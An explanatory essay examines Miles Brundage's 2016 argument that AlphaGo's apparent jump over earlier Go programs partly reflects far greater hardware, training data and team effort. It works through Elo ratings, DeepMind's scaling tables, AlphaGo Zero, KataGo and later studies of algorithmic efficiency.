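# Was AlphaGo ahead of trend? Miles Brundage's 2016 argument about hardware, data and effort

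## Why did AlphaGo's first win look like a break in progress?

DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a head start, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Many people who followed computer Go had expected such a result to take another ten years, and some observers took the surprise as evidence that far more powerful AI systems might arrive just as abruptly. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, replied in February 2016 that nobody could attribute AlphaGo's lead to a jump in algorithms without first adjusting for hardware, training data and effort. Judging his reply requires knowing how strong the earlier programs were and a little about how Go players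 measure strength.

### Ranks, stones and Elo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more territory at the end wins.

Beginners at Go start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. Above that are the amateur dan ranks, which rise from 1 to 7. Professionals have separate ranks, from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur a two-stone handicap should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter or a third of a stone apart, so all nine span only two or three stones.

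To compare programs with each other, researchers mostly use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Only the gap between two ratings carries information. If one player leads another by D points, the stronger player's expected score (the average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0) is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point lead should win roughly three games in four, since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32 and 1/1.32 is 0.76. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the gap from a record of wins and losses: D = 400 × log10(wins/losses). This works well for close contests but badly for lopsided ones, where a single game can change the estimate by a hundred points.

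### The programs before AlphaGo

The methods that succeeded at chess did poorly at Go. Go has many more possible moves per turn, about 200 compared with 20 in chess, according to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, which covered the announcement of AlphaGo. Go positions are also harder to judge, because a chess program can get a fair idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, and Go has no similar shortcut.

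In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way forward with Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It then plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves and credits the result to every move along the path. It repeats this many thousands of times, more and more often choosing the moves that have had good results. Averaging the results gives a surprisingly useful estimate of how good each move is, even though the individual random games are played badly.

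Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, worked this way, and so did Zen, by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima. By 2009 such programs could hold low amateur dan ranks on KGS, an online Go server, and in 2011 Zen reached 5 dan there in fast games. With a four-stone head start, Zen beat a 9-dan professional in 2012 and Crazy Stone beat another in 2013.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), the best survey of the longer record, put progress in Go at about one stone a year over three decades. For the early years, Katja Grace used informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. He warned that the data were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. For the 1990s, the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, whose winning program played strong young Go students at large handicaps. Progress there averaged slightly less than a stone a year but was uneven.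 The handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not fall at all over another three years. The KGS ratings after 2009 are better evidence, and Zen's rose by close to one dan a year.

Progress in computer Go seems to have slowed after about 2012. The handicap for a program against a professional was still four stones in 2014, and in March 2016 Zen won with three. These were only a few exhibition games against veteran champions, but the server ratings are consistent with them. Around the start of 2016, Facebook's researchers measured their own program as level with Zen and Crazy Stone at 5 dan, the rank Zen had reached in 2011.

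That program, darkforest, also already contained one of AlphaGo's main ingredients. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical connections adjusted in training, with few hand-written rules) to predict the next three moves of a human game from the board position. Training took about two weeks on a single machine with four graphics processors. The best version held a stable 3 dan on KGS without any search, choosing moves purely by pattern. Adding Monte Carlo tree search brought it to 5 dan, and an enlarged version came third in the server's January 2016 tournament, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu note that it would have come first but for a time-management bug that made it lose a won game against Zen. So neural networks were plainly working in Go outside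 DeepMind, and within months they had brought a newcomer level with the best existing programs, though not past them.

### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind kept the tree search and put two neural networks inside it. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe how the team built them.

The team first trained a policy network, which looks at a position and proposes likely good moves. It learned from 30 million moves in games between human experts until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time. Imitation alone could improve its play only so much, so the network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to wins. Without any lookahead, the resulting network could beat leading programs that built enormous search trees.

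DeepMind then trained the value network on those self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. Earlier programs could make that estimate only by playing out random games.

During a match the two networks steer the search:

1. From the current position, AlphaGo follows a line of play, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly and that have done well so far. Most of the 200 or so legal moves get little or no attention, which keeps the tree narrow.
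2. On reaching a new position it asks the value network for an estimate of the winner, and also plays the game out quickly to the end, as older programs did. The estimate lets it judge a position without searching all the way down.
3. It passes the result back up the line, updating its opinion of each move on the way.
4. After many repetitions it plays the move that has fared best.

AlphaGo's policy network predicted human moves only slightly better than an earlier network had. Silver and Hassabis compared its 57% accuracy with a previous record of 44%, but Tian and Zhu cite an earlier paper, by a group that included Silver, with 55%. Their own network also reached 57%, so predicting human moves cannot be what separated AlphaGo from darkforest. AlphaGo also had the value network and the round of self-play, which darkforest lacked. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal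 who had no part in the work, told Scientific American that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined the ingredients.

### The results

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion and a 2-dan professional, behind closed doors in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played at a faster pace. DeepMind kept the match quiet until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the team's paper.

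AlphaGo's results against other programs were far more one-sided. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games (99.8%) against a field that included Crazy Stone and Zen. Under the Elo formula, that record implies a gap of about 1,080 points. This is only a rough guide, because one more loss would have cut the gap to about 960, and the record combines opponents of different strengths. Handicap games are a more reliable measure. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo also beat these programs after giving them four free moves at the start, which puts it at least four stones ahead.

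Even then, few experts thought AlphaGo could beat the best human players. Lee Sedol judged from the Fan Hui games that it had reached the top of the amateur level, and that he could give it a handicap of a stone or two. Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, predicted that Lee would win. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016.

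### The case for a break

The most quoted forecast came from Coulom, who was better placed to judge than almost anyone. In the spring of 2014 the journalist Alan Levinovitz attended the UEC Cup, a yearly computer Go tournament whose finalists go on to play a professional. Wired published his report on 12 May (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014). Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years" (quoted in the blog post *The Mystery of Go*, 2014), and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought ten years might prove too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui seventeen months after the article came out.

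DeepMind surprised other experts besides Coulom. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) had suggested in *Go-bot, Go* that randomness, in the form of the Monte Carlo approach, might finally let AIs master the game. Fotland, whose guesses supply part of Grace's historical curve, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute known for warning about the dangers of AI, drew the largest conclusion from the win. On 27 January 2016, the day of the announcement, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before very advanced AI, unlike self-driving cars or Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov. He called it "a break of at least one decade faster than trend".

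The first concerned the kind of program that had won. Human masters learn Go largely by intuition, and the brute calculation that works in chess fails in Go. If a fairly generic learning method could acquire something like that intuition, then human intelligence might be less complicated than people supposed, and existing algorithms might already be reaching its foundations. The second concerned whether progress is smooth. Yudkowsky held that AlphaGo was evidence against the belief that everything stays on a smooth exponential and that new algorithmic ideas never produce sudden gains in competence. Grace's survey, which Yudkowsky's institute had published two years before, had found that algorithms mostly improved incrementally and fairly smoothly from year to year.

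Yudkowsky credited the observation about a lost decade to AlphaGo's creators, but Silver and Hassabis reported that day only that experts had predicted a win over an elite professional was at least ten years away. That prediction didn't match the trend in past results. A program that needed four stones in 2014 and gained one a year would have drawn level with those veteran professionals around 2018. Coulom's date of 2024 assumes slower progress or a stronger opponent. Not all expert predictions were too late. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, also predicted about ten years, which turned out nearly right, though he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part.

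### Measuring the break in years

One way to make "faster than trend" precise comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. For instance, the 2007 jump in one long-running list of chess program ratings equalled a little over five years of earlier progress. Discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five such cases. Applying the definition still requires judgement about how to extend the old trend.

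For Go, the size of the jump depends almost entirely on which earlier trend is used. Suppose AlphaGo was four stones stronger than the best existing programs, the minimum that the handicap games imply. At Grace's long-run rate of one stone a year, that lead equals four years of progress at once. This is a real jump, but it is smaller than the chess example and no bigger than the step from seventeen stones to thirteen that the Ing Cup recorded in a single year. After 2012 progress was slower, and programs took about four years to go from needing four stones against a professional to needing three. At that rate, the same lead equals sixteen years of progress, well into the range that AI Impacts calls rare.

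The longer record does not settle whether AlphaGo was a break in progress either. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. They played at amateur level for nearly all of that time, then passed through the professional ranks in about two years. Those ranks span only two or three stones, so even a program improving at the old rate of a stone a year would have crossed them quickly.

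Both estimates of the jump also compare programs without adjusting for the hardware they ran on. Grace's survey had attributed around half of earlier progress in Go to faster hardware.

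## What did Brundage argue?

Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* on his blog on 28 February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, republished it on 8 March, the day before Lee Sedol's first game. Brundage was therefore judging the version that had beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, and few people outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since.

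Brundage was responding to the first reactions to AlphaGo's win. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". AI researchers were about as impressed, and one of the experts in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) rated it a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue. Brundage agreed that it was impressive, but he thought people were using the improvement in results to judge how much the methods had improved, without allowing for DeepMind's use of far more hardware and people than earlier Go projects, and perhaps better data.

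### More than one state of the art

This idea comes from a workshop paper he had finished two months earlier. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) pointed out that the best available performance in machine vision depends on whether you run the algorithm on an ordinary consumer computer or on the world's largest cluster. Either figure may be the right one, depending on what you want to know. He suggested that researchers talk about "states of the art" in the plural and report the hardware, training data and human help behind each result.

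A record can fall because someone has found a better method or run a similar one with more resources than anyone had used before. Brundage thought that comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up these two causes. Crazy Stone was among the best programs a small team could build with modest hardware, while AlphaGo was the best that over a dozen leading researchers could build with a huge cluster, and nobody had tried an effort of that size before.

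Brundage recognised that the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate. Faster hardware lets the same algorithm play better, or play equally well in less time. It also lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. And some software advances are ways of using many machines at once. An algorithm that runs well on hundreds of processors has an important advantage over one that can't, but comparing the two on equally small machines would miss it.

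### Hardware, data and effort

The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs (graphics processors, which are well suited to running neural networks). AlphaGo used somewhat less hardware in the match against Fan Hui, with 1,202 CPUs, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a web page that tracks games between programs and people. Brundage looked for other Go programs with hardware comparable to AlphaGo's and found none with more than about 36 CPUs. The largest version of Facebook's darkforest had 64 GPUs but only 8 CPUs. At a November 2014 event listed on the same web page, the programs ran on two-core laptops.

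DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and its rating ranged from around 2200 Elo to well over 3000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. Brundage thought that with a single GPU it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He also thought DeepMind had compared it with programs that were a little out of date. An experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks, and darkforest was improving quickly. He estimated that AlphaGo was "probably" still ahead on equal hardware, but by much less than the published results suggested. Running Zen or Crazy Stone on a cluster like AlphaGo's would have been a good test, but he knew of no such results.

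The same figures led Brundage to the less reassuring idea that human players may occupy only a small part of the range of possible skill, since more hardware can take one program from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in a single leap. So a hardware explanation makes AlphaGo less impressive as an advance in algorithms, but it doesn't make sudden jumps in performance less likely.

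The argument about data is the weakest of the three. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games from KGS, and Brundage thought these might account for some of its strength, but he admitted that he had not looked carefully at what other programs had used. Darkforest also learned from human games and predicted human moves as accurately as AlphaGo did, so the human games probably explain little of the difference between the two. The rest of AlphaGo's training data came from games against itself, and producing those mainly takes computing power.

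Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people had worked on AlphaGo. The lower number came from a remark by David Silver, one of the project's lead researchers, and the higher one from the author list of the *Nature* paper. Only one or two people had worked on darkforest. He thought AlphaGo was closer in scale to Deep Blue, or to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, than to any earlier computer Go project. He argued that we should be less surprised by progress on a problem when a large group of very able people is working on it.

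The team also knew a lot about Go. Silver and his colleague Aja Huang had both worked on Go programs, and Brundage argued that this experience shaped the design of the two networks and the order of the training. The tree search also contained some hand-written Go knowledge. He thought it would have been much stronger evidence of progress towards general AI if DeepMind had applied DQN, its existing program for learning Atari video games, to Go and got the same result. Still, he allowed that ideas developed for Go might be useful elsewhere.

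I find no fault with the direction of any of these adjustments, but their size is another matter.

 

Effort is the hardest of the three to quantify. DeepMind's tests show roughly how playing strength changes with the number of processors, but nobody knows how many stones stronger a program should be when twenty people build it instead of two.

### Had experts really expected another decade?

Brundage also disputed that AlphaGo had arrived ten years early. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, only individual remarks such as Coulom's, and other people had been more optimistic. At a conference in early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage had written on Twitter in January 2015 that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go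 within two years. Alex Champandard reported that experts at a gathering on game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress.

These examples show that experts disagreed, but Brundage picked them as informally as the people he criticised had picked theirs. Champandard's report is the most useful, because the experts in it had considered what would happen if someone put in much more effort, which is the question Brundage thought forecasters should ask.

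Brundage put little weight on experts' intuitions. In his literature review for the workshop paper, he had found that quantitative forecasts of technology generally do better than qualitative ones, and that predictions about AI based on explicit models generally do better than intuition. For Go, he cited the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in playing strength in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counted this forecast as one year off.

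Someone could easily have reached that number in 2011. Zen had risen from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 4 dan in 2011, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. It earned its 4-dan rating by winning 60 of 83 games in 24 hours, as Laird reported in *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011). Zen was therefore gaining one and a half ranks a year. If the best professionals are two or three stones above a 7-dan amateur, a 4-dan program improving at that pace would catch them in about four years.

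But progress slowed after 2012, and by 2015 the older programs were well below Yamashita's line. AlphaGo then closed the gap in a single jump. The forecast was nearly right about the date only because the unexpected slowdown and the unexpected jump roughly cancelled out, so it is poor evidence that progress was smooth.

Brundage knew about the slowdown, and thought Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had redone the calculation in 2015. He doubted that anyone extrapolating this way would have predicted a wait of ten years or more, especially given the recent gains from neural networks. The prediction depends on which years the forecaster uses. At the pace of 2012 to early 2016, about four years per stone, eliminating the remaining three-stone handicap would have taken another twelve years.

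### How strong is the conclusion?

Brundage thought the wider context should make people "at least slightly decrease" their estimate of how large, sudden and significant AlphaGo's win was. He accepted that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule if judged by reported performance alone. But he wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware, especially since hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

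Brundage showed that the people announcing a break in algorithmic progress had no estimate of how strong a Go program should be in a given year with given resources. He didn't have one either, so he couldn't show that AlphaGo was on trend once you account for hardware.

Adjusting for hardware might not shrink the jump when it is measured in years. Grace's long-run rate of one stone a year includes gains from faster computers. If hardware accounts for half of that rate, better algorithms contributed only about half a stone a year. Suppose AlphaGo's four-stone lead shrinks to two stones on equal hardware. At half a stone a year, two stones is still four years of progress. The adjustment makes AlphaGo look less like a break from the trend only if hardware explains a larger share of its lead than of earlier progress. This is quite plausible given the size of the cluster, but it needs measuring.

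Such models were still rare four years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, described modelling AI progress as an ambitious goal that had seen few efforts. It mentioned some simple extrapolations and listed models with several inputs, of the kind Brundage had proposed, as welcome future work.

Brundage took AlphaGo as evidence that deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) keeps improving with more hardware and data, and that reaching human level does not in itself slow it down. He had seen the same pattern in Atari games, where programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score was around six times the human benchmark. But he saw little progress towards general systems. DeepMind's methods could produce programs for many tasks, but each program was still narrow.

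Brundage also said in advance which results should change people's minds. If AlphaGo beat Lee, they should become more confident that deep reinforcement learning scales, and if it lost, they should suspect that some kinds of thinking are harder to achieve with this method. They should also be more impressed if a program learned to play as well from self-play alone, or if policy and value networks produced superhuman play in other games. On 1 March he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee, based partly on extending DeepMind's hardware results to longer thinking times. AlphaGo won, and DeepMind later built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play. By Brundage's standard, both results should make us think more highly of the methods, and AlphaGo Zero also weakens his point about human data. In January 2017, he thought he had been right about the importance of hardware and the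 narrow range of human skill.

### The same adjustment for Atari

In January 2018, Brundage graded forecasts he had made a year earlier, and hardware came up again. Several of the forecasts concerned how well a single learning method would do across about fifty Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. The best median score in 2016 had been about 150%. He extended the trend on a graph and predicted with 80% confidence that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017, and with 60% confidence that it would be above 400%. He also predicted, with 60% confidence, a mean score between 1,500% and 4,000%.

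All three forecasts came true. A system called Ape-X reached a median of 434%, and another result put the mean above 1,500%. But Ape-X used a great deal of computing power and far more game experience than earlier systems. Among systems with resources comparable to those of 2016, the best median Brundage knew of was 223%, from a system called Rainbow. The best median therefore rose by 284 percentage points during the year, but by only 73, about a quarter as much, when resources were roughly equal.

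Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing AI, to help him judge the results. Bellemare thought that all three forecasts would have failed if the systems had been compared on equal compute, and that a result like Ape-X's was partly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He also saw a case for making these methods work on large distributed systems, which is itself a technical achievement.

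Brundage left the forecasts marked as true because he had not specified equal compute when he made them, but he warned that readers who overlooked the difference in compute might overestimate progress. He also noted that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those based on a few experts' opinions or on how fashionable a research area was. Extending the Atari trend therefore worked well for predicting the best score achieved, but badly for predicting what researchers could do with the previous year's resources.

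## How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware?

The effect of hardware on a single program is easier to see in Go than in Atari, because DeepMind tested it directly. For its 2016 *Nature* paper, DeepMind had many configurations of AlphaGo play each other and rated their strength. Brundage based his hardware argument on these ratings.

### DeepMind's scaling study

The table shows eight versions of AlphaGo, each of which had two seconds per move. Four ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and between one and eight GPUs, and the other four spread the work across many machines. The search threads explore different continuations in parallel.

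| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 | 47 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 | 142 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 | 61 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 | 28 |

The largest version of AlphaGo had 280 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the smallest, and its rating was 987 points higher. More than half of that difference came from adding a second GPU. Going from two GPUs to 280 added only another 430 points.

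### One GPU against Crazy Stone

The *Nature* paper rated Crazy Stone at about 1,929, so AlphaGo's lead over it falls from 961 points on eight GPUs to 252 on one. Under the Elo formula, a 252-point lead gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−252/400)), or 0.81, so the one-GPU version should win about four games in five.

Brundage called that version "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen, which understates its 250-point lead. DeepMind later said that the version that played Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and it rated the two about 600 points apart. At about 200 points per stone, a 250-point lead is worth a little more than one stone. That is about a year of progress at Grace's long-run rate, or five years at the slow pace after 2012. Still, Brundage was right that the lead shrinks dramatically, by about three quarters.

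But the result depends on choosing one GPU rather than two. With two, AlphaGo leads Crazy Stone by 809 points and should win about 99 games in 100.

The likely reason is that the GPUs couldn't keep up with the CPUs, because running a large neural network takes far longer than playing out a game with quick, rough moves. Tian and Zhu report that their machine for darkforest could play out 16,000 games a second, while four GPUs needed a fifth of a second to evaluate 128 positions. At those speeds, a single GPU would evaluate about one position for every hundred games played out. AlphaGo's search chose moves with a faster, cruder method until the networks' results arrived, so with 40 threads and one GPU it must often have been searching without those results.

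This makes one GPU a poor test of what AlphaGo's algorithms could do on modest hardware. Someone designing a program for a single GPU would probably have used fewer threads or smaller networks, and might have got a much better player. Programs also had more time to think in the tournament that produced Crazy Stone's rating, about five seconds a move compared with two in the scaling study. The eight-GPU AlphaGo is rated 2,890 in both, so the two sets of ratings appear to share a scale, but the difference between a rating from one and a rating from the other only roughly predicts the result of a match on equal time. On the other hand, the one-GPU machine still had more CPUs than Crazy Stone, which used no GPU.

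Brundage suggested that the best comparison might be with darkforest on equivalent hardware. Nobody ran that test, but the published set-ups allow a crude comparison. Darkforest held its 5-dan rank on KGS with 44 GPUs and 13 seconds a move, or 572 GPU-seconds. AlphaGo on eight GPUs used 16 GPU-seconds a move and rated far above Zen and Crazy Stone, which were about as strong as darkforest. This comparison somewhat favors AlphaGo, because darkforest had far less CPU power and its search waited for the network at each new position. But Facebook had plenty of GPUs, and its program was still well behind.

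### The projection for Lee Sedol

Brundage also used the scaling study to estimate how AlphaGo would do against Lee. He plotted its rating against the number of GPUs and extended the line to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, treating extra thinking time as a substitute for extra hardware. His post has the graph without the arithmetic, but the following reconstruction comes close:

1. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 is a 35-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. AlphaGo gained 278 points, about 54 per doubling.
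2. Going from 2 seconds a move to 300 is a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings.
3. At 54 points each, those doublings add about 390 points to the largest version's 3,168, giving roughly 3,560.

Brundage's graph reached a rating of about 3,500, which he took to be around Lee's level. The extrapolated rating depends heavily on which rows of the table are used to calculate the slope. Between 176 and 280 GPUs, AlphaGo gained 42 points per doubling, and extending that rate gives about 3,470. Between 64 and 280 GPUs, it gained about 109 points per doubling, which gives 3,950.

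Brundage warned that the returns to hardware might fall at higher levels of skill, and he also expected DeepMind to improve the algorithms before the match with Lee. The version that beat Lee did have better networks, and DeepMind later rated it at 3,739, compared with 3,144 for the Fan Hui version. We therefore can't tell from the win whether the Fan Hui version would have beaten Lee with more time per move.

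A longer record gives a similar slope. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected 104 results for Go programs since 1990 and compared each program's strength with the computing power it used. They estimated strength from the ranks of human opponents and the handicaps. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points, or about 74 per doubling. Computing power and strength both rose over time, so the correlation might have been a coincidence. To check, they also compared changes from one result to the next and found a gain of 209 points per tenfold increase.

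If a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 246 points, Crazy Stone would have needed roughly 8,000 times as much computing power to make up 961 points. An eight-GPU machine is far less than 8,000 times as powerful as the computer Crazy Stone used, so hardware explains only part of the lead. But computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go strength in this data, compared with 88% in chess, and programs were typically about 400 points above or below the fitted line. It was therefore not unusual for a program to be several hundred points stronger than expected from its hardware.

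The slope also isn't purely an effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues point out that spending on computing for Go peaked twice, first in 2008, when MoGo's developers ran the program on supercomputers. They had just adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a better algorithm that made the extra hardware worth buying because it makes good use of many processors.

### What did the neural networks add?

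DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, on a single machine and with five seconds a move. The full program was rated 2,890. Without the value network it fell to 2,416, and with neither network it fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Tian and Zhu put this CPU-only version at about 3 dan, which is decent but unexceptional for a search program. These tests are better evidence about algorithms than the one-GPU comparison, because the machine stayed the same.

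The policy network was also strong without search. Brundage thought this was one of the most interesting findings in the paper, but he overstated it when he wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing program that used it. The *Nature* paper rated the network alone at 1,517, above open-source search programs such as Pachi but about 400 points below Crazy Stone. Darkforest's network, also without search, won 94% of its games against Pachi at 10,000 playouts a move and 73% at 100,000, but its 3-dan rank was two ranks below Zen's. A single network without search had roughly caught up with good search programs, though not the best ones, and it needed very little compute to play.

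The 1,433-point gap between the stripped-down program and the full one came from the networks and the eight GPUs together. The stripped-down program would have gained nothing from the GPUs, and the full program couldn't have run its networks fast enough without them.

### AlphaGo Zero and the cost of training

In October 2017 DeepMind announced the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs (Google's own chips for running neural networks), while its opponent used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

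Based on the average slope from the scaling study, cutting the hardware to a twelfth should have made AlphaGo almost 200 points weaker. Instead, it became much stronger. DeepMind (2017) said better chips explained some of the fall in power consumption since the Fan Hui match, when AlphaGo used 176 GPUs, but credited the change of algorithm with making AlphaGo Zero so much more powerful and efficient. This result implies that playing hardware was not the main source of AlphaGo's strength.

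The obvious reply is that DeepMind had moved computation from the match to training. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to predict the moves that its own search selected. Better predictions improved the search, and the network then learned from the improved results. After millions of games, the network could find without searching much of what had previously taken a long search. A program trained this way therefore needs less hardware during a match.

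Brundage's post compared only the hardware used for playing, not for training. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine doing a million billion calculations a second for five years. That made it the largest AI experiment up to then, and it probably cost around $10 million. Carey doesn't separate the three-day version that beat the Lee version 100–0 from a stronger one that trained for 40 days, so the figure may overstate the compute needed for that win.

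*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) tracks the training compute of notable AI systems. It found that the record for training compute doubled about once a year between 2015 and 2022, but considerably faster if AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master are excluded. Including them flattens the trend because they used so much compute so early that later systems took years to surpass them.

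The original AlphaGo used much less training compute, but still more than its rivals. According to the *Nature* paper, DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about three weeks on human games, one day on self-play, and one week on the value network. That is around 1,450 GPU-days, about 26 times what Facebook used to train darkforest's network, and it excludes the compute used to generate games for the value network. Brundage could have strengthened his case by including this. But more training compute helps only if there is something useful to train, and Facebook had no value network.

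*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) provides the best evidence of how much of AlphaGo Zero's training compute Go required. Wu's program, KataGo, also learned from self-play, without human games. After 19 days on about 27 GPUs, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. KataGo's training took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF used on the same type of GPU. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had taken about 41 TPU-years to learn Go.

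Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in shorter runs to see how much each had helped. The most valuable was training the network to predict who would own each point on the board and what the final score would be, as well as who would win. These extra predictions give the program more direct feedback about which parts of the board it misjudged than the result alone. Without them, training took 1.65 times as long. Multiplying the effects of all six groups of improvements gives a combined speedup of about 9 times. Wu thought this was an underestimate, and that differences in engineering explained some of the rest.

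KataGo shows that better algorithms could replace most of the computing power used to train ELF. But Wu started with a method that DeepMind had already shown to work at enormous scale, and it is much easier to make a method more efficient once it is known to work.

### Can algorithms and hardware be separated?

Asking how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware assumes that the contributions of hardware and algorithms can be separated. Researchers have long tried to separate them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's finding that, across several fields including Go, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. More recent work on language models suggests that the two contributions can't always be separated.

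Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation a new training method saves compared with an old one. If the old method needs C calculations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the efficiency gain. When f is the same at every scale, the contributions of hardware and algorithms can be separated, because a method that is ten times as efficient is worth ten times as much hardware, however much hardware the user already has.

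This was roughly true for many of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the gains were small. The exception was the biggest advance, the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network for processing text) to the Transformer (the design behind modern language models). The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the computing power used for a typical notable model of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. The researchers attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that became more valuable with scale. The extrapolation is long, since none of the models they trained for the comparison had more than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A small error in the slope would change the totals considerably.

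They also found that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. One series of models improved by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. In a milder example from Go, KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF but only about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project using a similar method. Some of KataGo's improvements helped little early in training and more later, so their value also depended on scale.

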